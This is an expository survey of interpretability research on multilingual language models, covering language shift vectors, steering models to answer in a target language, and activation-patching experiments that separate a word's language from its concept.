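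For each language, the researchers drew random tokens from transcripts of TED talks and averaged their output-word vectors. To translate an English word into French, they took its output-word vector, subtracted the English average and added the French one. They then ranked the vocabulary by dot product with the result. The test words came from a multilingual dictionary of 1,016 basic concepts, translated from English into eleven languages including Russian, Hebrew, Korean and Japanese. They kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens, which left 452 for Spanish and 42 for Korean. They removed the source word from the ranking because it often came first.

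| How the candidates were ranked | Correct word first (percent) | In first ten | In first hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| By similarity to the unchanged English vector | 3.6 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| By similarity to the shifted vector | 10.5 | 46.3 | 73.7 |
| By the model itself, when prompted to translate | 44.9 | 70.3 | 84.5 |

The shift improved the rank of the correct word in about 90 percent of cases and nearly tripled the share of cases in which that word ranked first. Translation worked better between related languages, such as Arabic and Hebrew, or French, Spanish and Italian.

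For the last row, Gonen and colleagues gave mBERT the sentence "The word 'dog' in French is:" with a blank to fill. They conclude from the gap between this method and the shift that mBERT stores most of its translation knowledge in a non-linear form. That may be right, but the prompt uses all of the model's layers, while the shift uses only its table of output words. Some of the gap could therefore come from knowledge that the layers contribute and the table doesn't contain in any form.

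Gonen and colleagues also tried removing language information from representations without moving them toward another language. They trained a linear classifier to recognise languages, deleted the direction it relied on, trained another on what remained, and repeated this twenty times. They did this for the last hidden states and the output-word vectors, then had mBERT predict words from the hidden states of English words in sentences. The share of English among the ten most likely words fell from 78 to 41 percent. Using a separate set of word vectors, they found that the average similarity in meaning between these words and the original only fell from 0.47 to 0.44. For "mother", the deletion removed "father", "native" and "mary" from the top ten and brought in words for mother in Russian, Polish, Greek and Persian.

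### Pushing a blank towards another language

In *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (2023), Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald found that pushing a hidden state towards another language did not favour translations over other words in that language. In mBERT and XLM-R, they masked a word in a sentence, such as "cherry" in "I ate a cherry", and pushed the last layer's hidden state at the blank towards Spanish. They compared how the probability changed for the Spanish word for cherry, a random Spanish word with the same number of tokens, and a random word from a third language.

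The researchers pushed hidden states along directions from linear classifiers trained to tell the two languages apart. As in the mBERT study, they trained a classifier, removed its direction and trained the next one on what remained. They stopped after four rounds because continuing until XLM-R's classifiers performed at chance took about 32 rounds and left the model producing gibberish. They then added the removed components back at three times their original size, with the sign that put the hidden state on the target language's side.

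Results were similar for English paired with Spanish, Finnish, Hindi or Korean. When Srinivasan and colleagues pushed a word's representation away from the language of the sentence, the correct translation and a random word from the target language each became more likely in 98 percent of cases in mBERT and 92 percent in XLM-R. Words from the original language became less likely, while words from a third language changed little. The push therefore changed the language, but the translation gained no more than other words in the target language.

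A second experiment used classifiers trained on artificially mixed sentences and tested them on thousands of factual statements. In mBERT, translations and random words again rose equally often (98 percent). In XLM-R, translations rose 95 percent of the time and random words 86 percent. This is the only one of the four comparisons that favours translation, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't treat it as an exception to their conclusion.

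### Why an equal boost can still translate

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a shift can produce correct translations without favouring them. In Gonen's method, x is the English word's vector, s the shift vector and y the output-word vector of a candidate. The candidate's score after the shift is

y · (x + s) = y · x + y · s

The second term depends on the candidate but not on the word being translated. Adding s raises each French word's score by the same amount whether the English word is "dog" or "cherry". Any information about which French word is correct must come from the first term, the similarity between the English word and the candidate before the shift.

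In the original toy example, the shift vector is (0, 0, −2) and the English word is "dog":

| Candidate | Score before the shift | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| English dog | 5 | 3 |
| French dog | 3 | 5 |
| English cat | 1 | −1 |
| French cat | −1 | 1 |

Both French words gain exactly two points, and the correct translation comes first because it was already ahead of the French word for "cat". A perfect additive model would therefore boost translations and random words equally. Srinivasan and colleagues measured the change in each word's probability, which can't distinguish such a model from one that has lost the meaning. To do that, they would need to measure where the translation ranked among the Spanish words after the push. This argument is exact for Gonen's method but approximate for Srinivasan's, because mBERT and XLM-R apply one more small transformation between the last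 hidden state and the output-word vectors.

One example suggests that the push damaged the meaning. The model was asked to fill in the blank after "One day while Cat was wandering about, he came to a", and before the push it favoured "friend", "house" and "dream". If the push had changed only the language, the model would have favoured the Spanish words for these. Instead, the most likely tokens after the push towards Spanish included "la" ("the"), "del" ("of the") and "más" ("more").

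The size of the push may explain this. Gonen and colleagues moved each word by the distance between two languages' averages, so it should land roughly where French words lie. Tripling a component along a classifier's direction isn't based on where the target language lies. If the push is too large, the second term in the sum outweighs the first, and the top candidates are the words furthest along the language direction, regardless of the sentence. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that their results depended on the strength of the push and the number of classifiers.

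The experiments also started from different representations: Gonen and colleagues used the vector of a known word, while the other experiment used the hidden state at a blank, which reflects all the words that might fit there. The masked word may not be the most likely of these, so its translation could rank below other suitable Spanish words even after a perfect change of language.

Moving a hidden state in an earlier layer is a different experiment. After a shift at layer six, for example, the remaining layers process the shifted state, and their response can depend on the concept and the language together. Chang and colleagues intervened at such layers, but they counted tokens, which does not measure whether the predicted words were right.

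### Language offsets among output words

The shift in mBERT works only if French words lie in roughly the same direction from their English counterparts in the table of output words. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) examined such offsets in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using lists of word pairs for 27 contrasts. Four were between languages: English–French ("April", "avril"), French–German, French–Spanish ("année", "año") and German–Spanish. The others included singular and plural, male and female, and country and capital. For each pair, they subtracted one word's output vector from the other's. Differences for the same contrast pointed in similar directions, and those for different contrasts were almost perpendicular on average. Differences for the same contrast lined up less closely in Llama 2 than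 in a small simulated model trained on artificial data, where their average cosine similarities were 0.97 or more.

They also checked whether the hidden states of sentences differ in the same way. For each of the four language pairs, they drew 150 translated sentence pairs from a collection of books, kept those between 20 and 150 tokens long, and averaged the differences between the paired hidden states. They then took the absolute cosine similarity between this average and the average output-word difference for each of the 27 contrasts. The French–Spanish difference between sentences aligned strongly with the French–Spanish offset between words, about as strongly with other language offsets, and only weakly with unrelated contrasts. Because of this alignment, moving a hidden state towards Spanish sentences also raises the scores of Spanish words.

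The directions for different language pairs overlap largely because the pairs share languages. The offset from German to Spanish equals the offset from French to Spanish minus the offset from French to German, so the three cannot all be perpendicular. If the averages of three languages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and any two of the offsets between them have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ignoring sign. All four language contrasts in the Llama 2 experiment involve French or German, and each shares a language with at least two of the others. Their overlap is therefore not evidence that the model confuses related languages. A better test compares pairs with no language in common, as Marinov and colleagues did in newer models.

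Jiang and colleagues also propose a reason why training would produce constant offsets. In a French text, a model must give "año" a far lower probability than "année", and in a Spanish text the reverse. The log of the ratio of the first probability to the second is the dot product of the hidden state with the vector for "año" minus the vector for "année". This dot product must therefore be strongly negative in French texts and strongly positive in Spanish ones. The same requirement applies to every other French–Spanish word pair. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the representations of the two contexts stay fixed, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network's weights) turns all these vector differences towards a single direction. The proof covers a simplified problem with only one contrast to learn, so it shows a tendency in training but doesn't guarantee the result in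 a full model.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result, in which English–French offsets share a direction that is perpendicular to the directions of contrasts that can vary independently of it. However, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that this method needs word pairs in which both words are single tokens. That favours languages whose words the tokenizer keeps whole, which are often the languages with the most training data.

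In their retest on Qwen3-4B, Marinov and colleagues faced the same limit. They estimated each language direction from all word pairs except the one being tested, so no pair contributed to its own score. The direction between male and female words gave a cleaner separation than most language directions. Hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia text separated clearly along directions that involved either language, and to some extent along the Italian–Portuguese direction. A French–Spanish shift would therefore also act partly as an Italian–Portuguese shift.

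They also report that the four Germanic languages they studied form a tetrahedron, or three-dimensional simplex, at right angles to a direction for the family as a whole. The shape alone is weak evidence, because any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. The finding that closely related languages sit nearer to each other within it is more informative.

### Word translation in newer models

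Work on text generators in 2025 and 2026 often uses a different kind of vector to translate words, called a function vector. Researchers average a model's internal activations while it performs a task, then add that average to its hidden states on a new input to trigger the same task. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) extracts a function vector from prompts that list several English words with their translations and end with a word still to translate. It uses the small multilingual generators Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya.

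A function vector from translation prompts may contain both the target language and the instruction to keep the meaning, whereas a shift vector, estimated from ordinary text, should contain no information about the task. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that the instruction can matter more than the language. The study added a single vector, averaged over translation prompts, to models' hidden states as they answered factual questions in many languages. Accuracy rose in every language, most of all in those with non-Latin scripts, and vectors made separately for each language did about as well as the single vector. The paper concludes that the models could already translate the answer, but that questions in other languages did not sufficiently engage this ability.

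*Translation Heads* (2026) identifies some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that affect which language Google's Gemma-3-4B writes in, and others that affect whether the output means the same as the source. The leading heads' average outputs had a cosine similarity of around 0.9 between translation directions that shared a source or target language. If this division holds generally, a language shift alone supplies only one of the two things a generative model needs to translate, and whether the meaning is preserved depends on what else the prompt asks for.

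The results also depend on the space in which the arithmetic is done. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested arithmetic such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing" on hidden states of Llama 2, both raw and transformed by the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings. For relations of this kind, the right word was the nearest neighbour 47 percent of the time with raw hidden states and 80 percent after the transformation. They suggest that much of the information in a hidden state has nothing to do with meaning and interferes with the comparison. Their test was easier than Gonen's, since the candidates were only the words in the same task and not the entire vocabulary. But the gain suggests that a shift may move a representation close to the right meaning and still fail a nearest-neighbour test, because the distances also reflect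 spelling, position and other features that the shift leaves unchanged.

Other recent work, such as *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), adds language vectors to steer whole passages, where the model can use the surrounding text to recover the meaning.

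## Can the language of a whole text be changed without changing what it says?

Text generators sometimes work out the right answer and then write it in the wrong language. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions in six languages to Qwen-3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the whole prompt was in one language, only 45 percent of the responses were in that language, and 52 percent were correct. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in another language, 8 percent of the responses matched the question's language, but accuracy rose to 61 percent. The 8 percent exaggerates the problem, since it is arguably reasonable to answer English instructions in English, but that doesn't explain the 45 percent for prompts written entirely in one language. BLOOM-7.1B, an older open model, had the opposite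 problem on a reading test, with 98 percent of its answers in the right language but a score of only 4 out of 100 for correctness.

These failures suggest that partly different computations determine an answer's content and its language. If so, steering should be able to change the language of a whole answer without changing its content. The word-level shifts in the previous section changed one vector and looked for the nearest word, but a whole answer has hundreds of tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small error can grow, although the model can also draw on the prompt at every step.

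### Adding a shift vector while the model writes

The most common method is to add a shift vector. To move a model from English to French:

1. Collect the same sentences in English and French.
2. Run them through the model and record the hidden state of every token after a chosen layer.
3. Average the hidden states for each language and subtract the English average from the French one. The result is the shift vector s.
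4. Divide s by its length and multiply it by a strength α.
5. While the model reads a prompt and writes its answer, replace each hidden state h at that layer with h + α·s/‖s‖.

With enough text, the sentences needn't be translations of each other, since differences in topic largely average out.

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* uses a variant of this method. It computes a vector for each language from parallel sentences, then adds the target's vector and subtracts the source's, which is the same as adding the shift vector. When the prompt and the answer are in the same language, the shift is zero, so the method adds only the target's vector. It steers every layer at once and can then rescale each hidden state to its original length, so that later layers receive vectors of the usual size.

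The researchers tested this on questions in seven languages, from German to Basque, that ended with an instruction to answer in a different language. Steering raised the share of lines that Llama 3.1 8B wrote in the requested language from 33 to 94 percent. The share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language rose only from 17 to 25 percent. Dividing the second share by the first suggests that about half of the unsteered answers in the right language were correct, compared with about a quarter of the steered ones. This suggests that steering lost some of the content, though the comparison is rough, because one figure counts lines and the other counts answers, and the unsteered model may have complied mostly on easy language pairs. Adding a small correction, trained on 4,400 translated examples, to the steering raised the share of correct answers in the requested language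 from 25 to 41 percent.

On a multiple-choice test in five languages, steering changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The model only had to give the correct option, so this shows that it still understood the questions but not whether it could write a good answer in the language. In one example, steering changed both the language and the content of the answer. Llama was asked in German for the star closest to Earth and told to answer in French. Without steering, it replied in German that the star was Proxima Centauri. With steering, it correctly replied in French that it was the Sun, although the sentence was ungrammatical.

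### Scoring language and relevance separately

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing steering methods. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as a request to explain quantum computing, in 32 languages that include Tibetan, Maltese and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations. The model gets every question in all 32 languages, and the steering method has to make it answer in a given target language, which makes 2,240 answers per target.

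F is the share of answers that a language classifier identifies as being in the target language. A second model, Qwen-3-8B, rates each answer 0 if it is unrelated or gibberish, 1 if it is partly relevant and 2 if it is clearly relevant and coherent. The relevance score R is the average rating divided by two. The steering score is the harmonic mean of F and R, 2FR/(F + R), which stays low unless both are high. A method that always produced the right language but only partly relevant answers would score 67 percent. R measures whether an answer stays on the subject, which is a weaker test than whether it keeps the same meaning, because the rating doesn't compare a steered answer with the one the model would have given without steering.

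These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shift vector | Adds the difference between two languages' averages | 84.5 |
| Language neurons | Switches on units that respond to the target language and switches off others | 80.1 |
| English instruction | Adds "Respond in German" to the prompt | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | Adds "Antworte auf Deutsch" | 67.3 |
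| Probe direction | Adds the direction a linear probe uses to recognise the language | 48.6 |
| Shift vector in a sparse autoencoder | Adds the shift to the autoencoder's features | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Adds the direction that best separates the language from others, given the spread within each | 23.6 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Strengthens the directions along which the target language's hidden states vary most | 15.1 |

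A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

The simplest vector worked best, and the additive model helps to explain why. The PCA method starts by mean-centering the target language's hidden states, which removes the language vector and leaves only variation within the language. The LDA direction is the difference between averages multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within languages, which favors directions in which hidden states vary little. Such directions suit a classifier, but adding them may move a hidden state to a region where no French text lies. The researchers suggest instead that the trained methods overfit to peculiarities of their training data.

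The instructions did worst when the target was English, with a score of 7.1. When the model was asked a question in Russian and told in English to respond in English, it wrote in Russian, while the shift vector produced English. For some languages with little training data, an English instruction worked better than the shift vector, scoring 80.3 against 32.9 on Georgian, 68.7 against 15.6 on Maltese and 33.5 against 8.5 on Tibetan. The model can evidently write Georgian, so the vector must have failed to elicit that ability. The table's averages also use the best layer and strength for each steering method, whereas the wording of the two instructions was fixed.

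### Choosing the layer and the strength

The best strength depends on the layer. In *CLaS-Bench*, a strength of 1 was enough to score over 80 percent in the early layers, while around layer 20 a strength of 5 worked best. Hidden states get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length has less effect in later layers. A vector that is too small leaves the language unchanged. A strong vector in an early layer makes the output incoherent, perhaps because every later layer processes the distorted hidden states. The same strength in a late layer did little damage.

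Content can also disappear while the text remains fluent. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 into Chinese on a question about why someone might prefer a small local business to a large chain store "even if the prices are higher". At a strength of 0.5, the translation left out the clause about prices. At 0.7, it was good. At 0.9, it kept the clause but translated "chain" with the word for a chain made of links. Across the whole test, translation quality tended to fall as the strength rose. The researchers attribute this to strong steering forcing the model into the language word by word, which leaves it little freedom to plan a sentence.

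Researchers disagree about which layers matter. *CLaS-Bench* places language-specific structure mainly in layers 16 to 32 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The language vectors there point in increasingly different directions and are furthest apart in layers 22 to 32, while most of the language neurons are in layers 24 to 28. A probe identifies the language more than 99 percent of the time from layer 14 onwards. The paper concludes that early layers are language-neutral, but its own steering results suggest otherwise, since a weak vector applied at early layers changed the output language. Martins and Dunn's classifier could also recognize some 200 languages from the first layer of a smaller Llama. Information about language is therefore already present in the early layers, and the distance between languages grows with depth.

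*ReCoVeR the Target Language* steered the layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, leaving out one layer at a time. Leaving out layer 1 or 2 did the most harm, followed by layers 22 to 27, while the middle layers mattered least. A single vector could still work well in the middle, because steering all the other layers can make up for a missing one.

### A rule for finding the layer in advance

The usual way to find a good layer is to try them all. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a measure that predicts it before any steering. At each layer, the researchers take the average hidden state of each of 21 languages, minus the average of all the others. They calculate the correlation between every pair of these vectors, which gives a 21 × 21 table with eigenvalues λ, and define

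f = λ_max / Σλ, s = 1 − f

The quantity f is called "multilinguality" and s is called "separability". f would be 1 if all the vectors lay along one line, and about 0.05 if the languages differed in unrelated directions. The rule is to steer where f and s are equal. The reasoning is that the model needs shared structure to write fluently, and the vector needs distinct languages to act on.

Since s is 1 − f, the two curves cross wherever f passes 0.5, a threshold that the researchers describe as a working definition and not an optimum. It's also unclear that f measures shared meaning. It is calculated only from the averages of whole languages, so it can't show whether a sentence and its translation lie close together. And vectors defined in this way cannot all point in the same direction, because with suitable weights they sum to zero. A high f may instead mean that the languages differ mainly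 along one axis, for example with English at one end and most of the others at the other.

The predictions were nevertheless good in both models tested. The curves crossed around layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B, and those layers best balanced reaching the target language with preserving quality. The test was demanding because the prompt, written in one of 20 languages, asked for a translation of an English sentence while the steering pushed the output into a third language. When the steering language matched the prompt's, quality in Llama instead rose steadily with depth, and Gemma did better in earlier layers. The best layer therefore depends on whether the vector has to overcome the prompt or only reinforce it.

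The researchers steered inside sparse autoencoders they trained on either English Wikipedia or Wikipedia in 21 languages. The multilingual ones worked better for translation and for summarizing English articles in another language, by a clear margin in Gemma and a smaller one in Llama. LLaMA-Scope, an existing set of autoencoders for Llama, had almost no separability at any layer, and steering with it achieved almost nothing. The paper's main comparisons report gains over the existing autoencoders, so they give little indication of how good the translations were. They also don't show that this approach beats adding a plain shift vector to the hidden states.

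### Language features from one language's text

LLaMA-Scope does contain usable language features. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found them in *LangFIR* using as few as ten sentences in the target language and no translations. Many features that are active in Polish text, for example, respond to punctuation or spacing and are active in every language. *LangFIR* filters these out by listing the features active in every Polish sentence, then removing those also active in every sequence of random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this typically left fewer than five features per language, and the strongest was active in its own language and almost inactive in the others.

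Deleting a language's two strongest features, by projecting their directions out of the hidden state, made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected other languages. The effect was largest in the late layers. Deleting the English features, however, changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that in models trained mostly on English, information about English is mixed with general concepts.

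For steering, they averaged each surviving feature's strength over the sample sentences, multiplied it by the feature's direction and added up the results. The model then received an English sentence with a request to translate it into an unnamed "target language". The score multiplies the share of outputs in the intended language by their BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation has in common with a reference translation. These averages cover twelve languages:

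| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| LangFIR features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Shift vector | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Shift vector over all autoencoder features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

LangFIR's small lead over the shift vector matters mainly because the method needs text in only one language. The Llama column helps explain the failure reported in *Multilingual Steering by Design*. A shift over the whole LLaMA-Scope dictionary scores 4.7, while a handful of features from the same dictionary scores 23.4. The dictionary contained language features, but averaging over all of it obscured them with features unrelated to language. Omitting the random-token filter had a similar effect, cutting the share of outputs in the right language by a factor of about 18.

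Both kinds of steering were worse than naming the language, the opposite of the result in *CLaS-Bench*. Which method works better seems to depend on the task. When Wong and colleagues asked models to read an English passage and answer a question about it in another language, naming the language scored 10.8, compared with 18.9 for the shift vector and 19.4 for LangFIR. The models almost always answered in English, which the researchers attribute to the long stretch of English text before the answer. All of these scores are low, and models that received no steering and no mention of another language scored 13.2.

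*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that adding a vector to every token also makes the model worse at predicting text in other languages. The paper instead adds the vector only at tokens where features of the target language are active. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, this method did about as well as the plain shift vector on Llama (22.6) but much worse on the two Gemma models (9.0 and 10.8).

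### Changing 400 numbers out of several thousand

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* claims that language identity is concentrated in a small set of a hidden state's dimensions, the individual numbers that make it up. The researchers looked for these dimensions in two ways, each using only 50 sentences. The first compares the final-layer averages for English and the target language. The second uses only target-language text and compares its middle-layer and final-layer averages, on the theory that the model moves from a shared space into a particular language between the two. Both times, they kept the 400 dimensions with the largest differences, which is 8 to 10 percent of the total in the models they tested. At a single middle layer, they then replaced the values of those dimensions with the target language's final-layer averages, multiplied by a strength factor, and left the other dimensions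 unchanged.

When the prompt asked for a translation without naming the language, the intervention made the two Llama 2 models write in the intended language 91 to 97 percent of the time. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 94 percent with one way of choosing dimensions and 77 percent with the other, and for Aya 23 8B, a more multilingual model, it was only 56 to 62 percent. Switching off and on the neurons associated with each language worked less often, 72 and 64 percent of the time in the two Llama 2 models, but its successful translations had higher BLEU scores, around 22 compared with 17 or 18. Question answering suffered more. Llama 2 13B scored 68 when it answered in English about English passages, and 26 to 27 when the intervention made it answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. Part of that drop comes from the task, because the model could copy the English answers from the passage but had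 to translate the others.

The experiment shows that changing a tenth of the dimensions is enough to change the language, but not that language is confined to them. Any shift vector has some large entries and many small ones, and the largest may well cause most of the change. The two methods of choosing 400 dimensions agreed on only 45 percent of them, though they agreed on 78 percent of the top 50, which suggests a smaller stable core. The method that compares layers can also pick up dimensions whose values grow with depth for reasons unrelated to language. This might help explain why, in Llama 2 7B, even French and Japanese share 88 of their 400 dimensions, when chance would give about 39. Chinese and Japanese share 193.

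Overwriting the 400 dimensions also deletes whatever they recorded about a particular word, while adding a constant vector preserves the differences between words. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* suggests that changing only a subset of dimensions may produce hidden states unlike any the later layers normally receive. In that paper's test, an earlier method of this kind cut Llama's accuracy on questions from 64 to 53 percent, compared with 61 percent with the full vector.

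### Steering with a related language's vector

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* used shift vectors to help models understand prompts that contained six worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. Adding the vector only to the hidden states of the examples, which moved them towards the language of the question, usually worked best. On school mathematics problems in twelve languages, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 61.0 to 65.9 percent. Having the model translate the examples first worked about as well, at 66.1 percent, but it had to generate 324 extra tokens per question.

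The vectors didn't depend much on the text they were computed from. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors computed from a test of whether one sentence follows from another raised the mathematics score from 73.6 to 77.0 percent, slightly more than vectors computed from mathematics problems did. This is reassuring, because Martins and Dunn's averages from parliamentary speeches had not worked well on short news sentences.

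To check whether a vector carries information about its own language, the researchers replaced it with others of the same length:

| Vector added to the examples | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0 |
| The question's own language | 65.9 |
| The nearest other language | 63.6 |
| A random direction | 62.4 |
| The most distant language | 62.1 |

The order fits the idea that related languages have similar vectors, but the evidence for transfer between them is thin. For Basque, the nearest language was Swahili, and its vector made the model do worse than no vector. The individual scores move in steps of 1.2 points, which implies 84 test questions per language, so the gap between the nearest language and a random direction is about twelve answers out of a thousand. The advantage of a language's own vector is three times as large, which is better evidence that the direction matters. However,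 a random direction also helped, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with language.

### Where the steered text gets its content

In all of these experiments, the prompt contains the content that the steered text has to convey. When a model translates a sentence, the hidden state from which it predicts the next word doesn't have to hold the whole meaning, because attention layers can fetch it from the tokens of the source sentence. Even if steering erased much of the meaning from that hidden state, the model could still recover it. The vector also doesn't have to keep the text in French by itself, because once the first few French words are in the context, a model tends to continue in that language.

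If the vector is also added to every token of the prompt, later layers have access to the source sentence only through shifted hidden states. If steering still works, those layers can extract the content after the shift. But the shift might act much like the instruction "translate this into French", causing the model to apply separate knowledge of how English sentences correspond to French ones. A model with no common concept for "dog" and "chien" could still produce the French sentence this way. So steering supports the claim that the language of the output can change while most of the content stays the same, but it doesn't establish that the content has the same representation in every language.

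Tamo and colleagues came closer to separating language from meaning by retraining only the final layers of Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B, which hold 3 to 5 percent of the parameters. Both models then answered in the intended language more than 98 percent of the time in six languages, about as often as after retraining the whole network, with no loss of accuracy. The frozen layers must therefore already have produced the content of the answer in a form that the final layers could turn into any of the six languages. That form could still have been English, which the final layers then translated.

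## Can language and meaning be swapped independently inside the model?

Steering alone can't establish whether "dog" and "chien" share a representation, because a steered model can still attend to its prompt. Activation patching gives stronger evidence because it can replace the hidden state of the word itself. Dumas and colleagues used it to change the language of a translation without changing the concept, and vice versa. They then tested whether a model can translate a word whose hidden state blends several languages.

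### Putting "book" into a prompt about "lemon"

The main model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each prompt lists five words with their translations, then gives a sixth word and stops at the opening quotation mark of its translation, so the next token shows which word the model is about to write. In the main example, the donor prompt asks for the German word "Buch" (book) in Italian, and the recipient prompt asks for the French word "citron" (lemon) in Chinese.

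Dumas and colleagues ran the donor prompt, copied the hidden state of its last token after one layer, and put it in the same place in the recipient's run, then let the remaining layers run as usual. They repeated this for every layer with 200 pairs of prompts. For each possible answer, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it, since "shop", for instance, can be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce" in French.

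| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | Source of the concept | Source of the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Chinese "lemon" | Recipient | Recipient |
| 12 to 16 | Italian "lemon" | Recipient | Donor |
| 17 to 31 | Italian "book" | Donor | Donor |

By layer 12, the last token's hidden state encodes that the answer should be in Italian. It doesn't yet encode "book", so the later layers still get "lemon" from the French word earlier in the recipient's prompt. The concept "book" enters the hidden state over roughly layers 16 to 20, and from then on it replaces "lemon" as well.

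To find out what the last token's state contains before layer 12, Dumas and colleagues used donor prompts that paired random words in random languages, which left the model no task to infer. Copying the state from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not hurt the model's performance, so the state there seems to mark only where an answer goes. When they shuffled the characters of the donor prompt, which destroyed this marker, the model mostly failed.

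The model's answer, the Italian word for "lemon", shows that the language can change while the concept stays the same, but it doesn't show that the concept has a language-neutral form. Language and concept are separate at layer 14 partly because they are at different tokens, with the language information at the final quotation mark and the concept several tokens earlier, at "citron". A model with a French-specific representation of "lemon" would give the same answer if it could translate the French word into Italian.

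### Two hypotheses about the concept

Dumas and colleagues therefore consider two explanations:

- **Independent**: the concept has the same representation whatever the language. The model works out the output language, then the concept, and the last layers turn the concept into a word of that language.
- **Entangled**: the concept always comes with its language. The model works out the output language, then the French version of "lemon", and applies knowledge specific to translating French into Chinese.

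For 100 languages, the independent model needs 100 ways of putting a concept into words, while the entangled model needs a separate mapping for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of languages. The entangled model therefore has far more to learn, which is a reason to expect independence, but a model could still fall somewhere between the two.

Both hypotheses fit the table, and both imply that some patch should produce the one combination missing from it, "book" in Chinese. To get it, Dumas and colleagues patched the word instead of the quotation mark. They replaced the hidden state of "citron" with that of the last token of "Buch", from a chosen layer onwards. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability when the patch began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. When it began later, the answer went back to "lemon", because information from the French word had already reached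 the prompt's last token. Since each patch also covered all the later layers, the success from layer 0 doesn't show that German and French words are interchangeable from the start. The states that matter are the ones the prompt's last token draws on, around layer 16.

### Averaging one concept over five languages

To tell the hypotheses apart, Dumas and colleagues used five donor prompts for "book". The input words were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the requested outputs were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of the five input words and wrote the average over "citron". If concept and language are independent, the concept part is the same in all five states, so

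average = concept("book") + average of the five language parts

and the model should still be able to translate it. If they are entangled, the average mixes five different things, and no pair-specific knowledge covers a blend of five languages. The probability of the right Chinese word should then fall.

Instead, it rose above the level reached with a single donor. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The order of events at the last token was less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, where the phase in which the model answered "lemon" in Italian was weaker. This suggests that language and concept arrive at nearly the same layers in these models.

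Averaging across languages is a stricter test than the rotations in earlier sections, because it works only if the languages use the same coordinates. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* found that small models, each trained separately on a single language, arrange matching text in similar ways. The similarity is greater when the models have more training data or the languages are closely related. But the paper's similarity measure ignores rotation, so it can't show that the models share coordinates.

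As a control, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-to-Italian translation prompts with different example words. This didn't raise the probability of the Chinese word for "book", so the gain comes from mixing languages rather than from smoothing out the influence of particular examples.

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the model could write at length about an averaged concept. Their prompts list words with dictionary definitions and end with a word to define. They replaced that word's hidden states with an average over other languages and had the model write the definition. A separate model scored how close each definition was in meaning to reference definitions from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. The definitions scored as well as or better than those the model wrote when given the word itself, and averaging over languages did slightly better than using one. Replacement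 states from translation prompts and definition prompts worked about equally well, so the word's representation doesn't seem to depend much on the task. Results were similar in English, Chinese and French, and with other languages in Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

### What else could make averaging help?

The result is strong evidence against the fully entangled model, but the improvement from averaging is hard to explain with a fully independent one. If the concept part were identical in all five languages, averaging couldn't improve it. Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging works like a majority vote, because the model may identify the concept correctly from some languages and not from others. That explanation requires each language's version of the concept to be slightly different.

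The additive model represents such differences as interaction, which averaging reduces. If the interactions in five languages are unrelated, their average has a fifth of the variance. In the NLLB-200 encoder, when the input is a single word, concept accounts for about 1.5 times as much variation as interaction, and averaging five languages would then raise that to about 7.5 times. Nobody has measured these shares in Llama 2, but averaging could still help in a model where language and concept are substantially entangled, as long as the part shared across languages is large enough.

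Averaging could also help in several other ways:

- Words have more than one sense. English "book" can also mean to reserve, and a single foreign word may have its own second meaning. Five languages seldom share the same ambiguity, so the average favours the sense they have in common.
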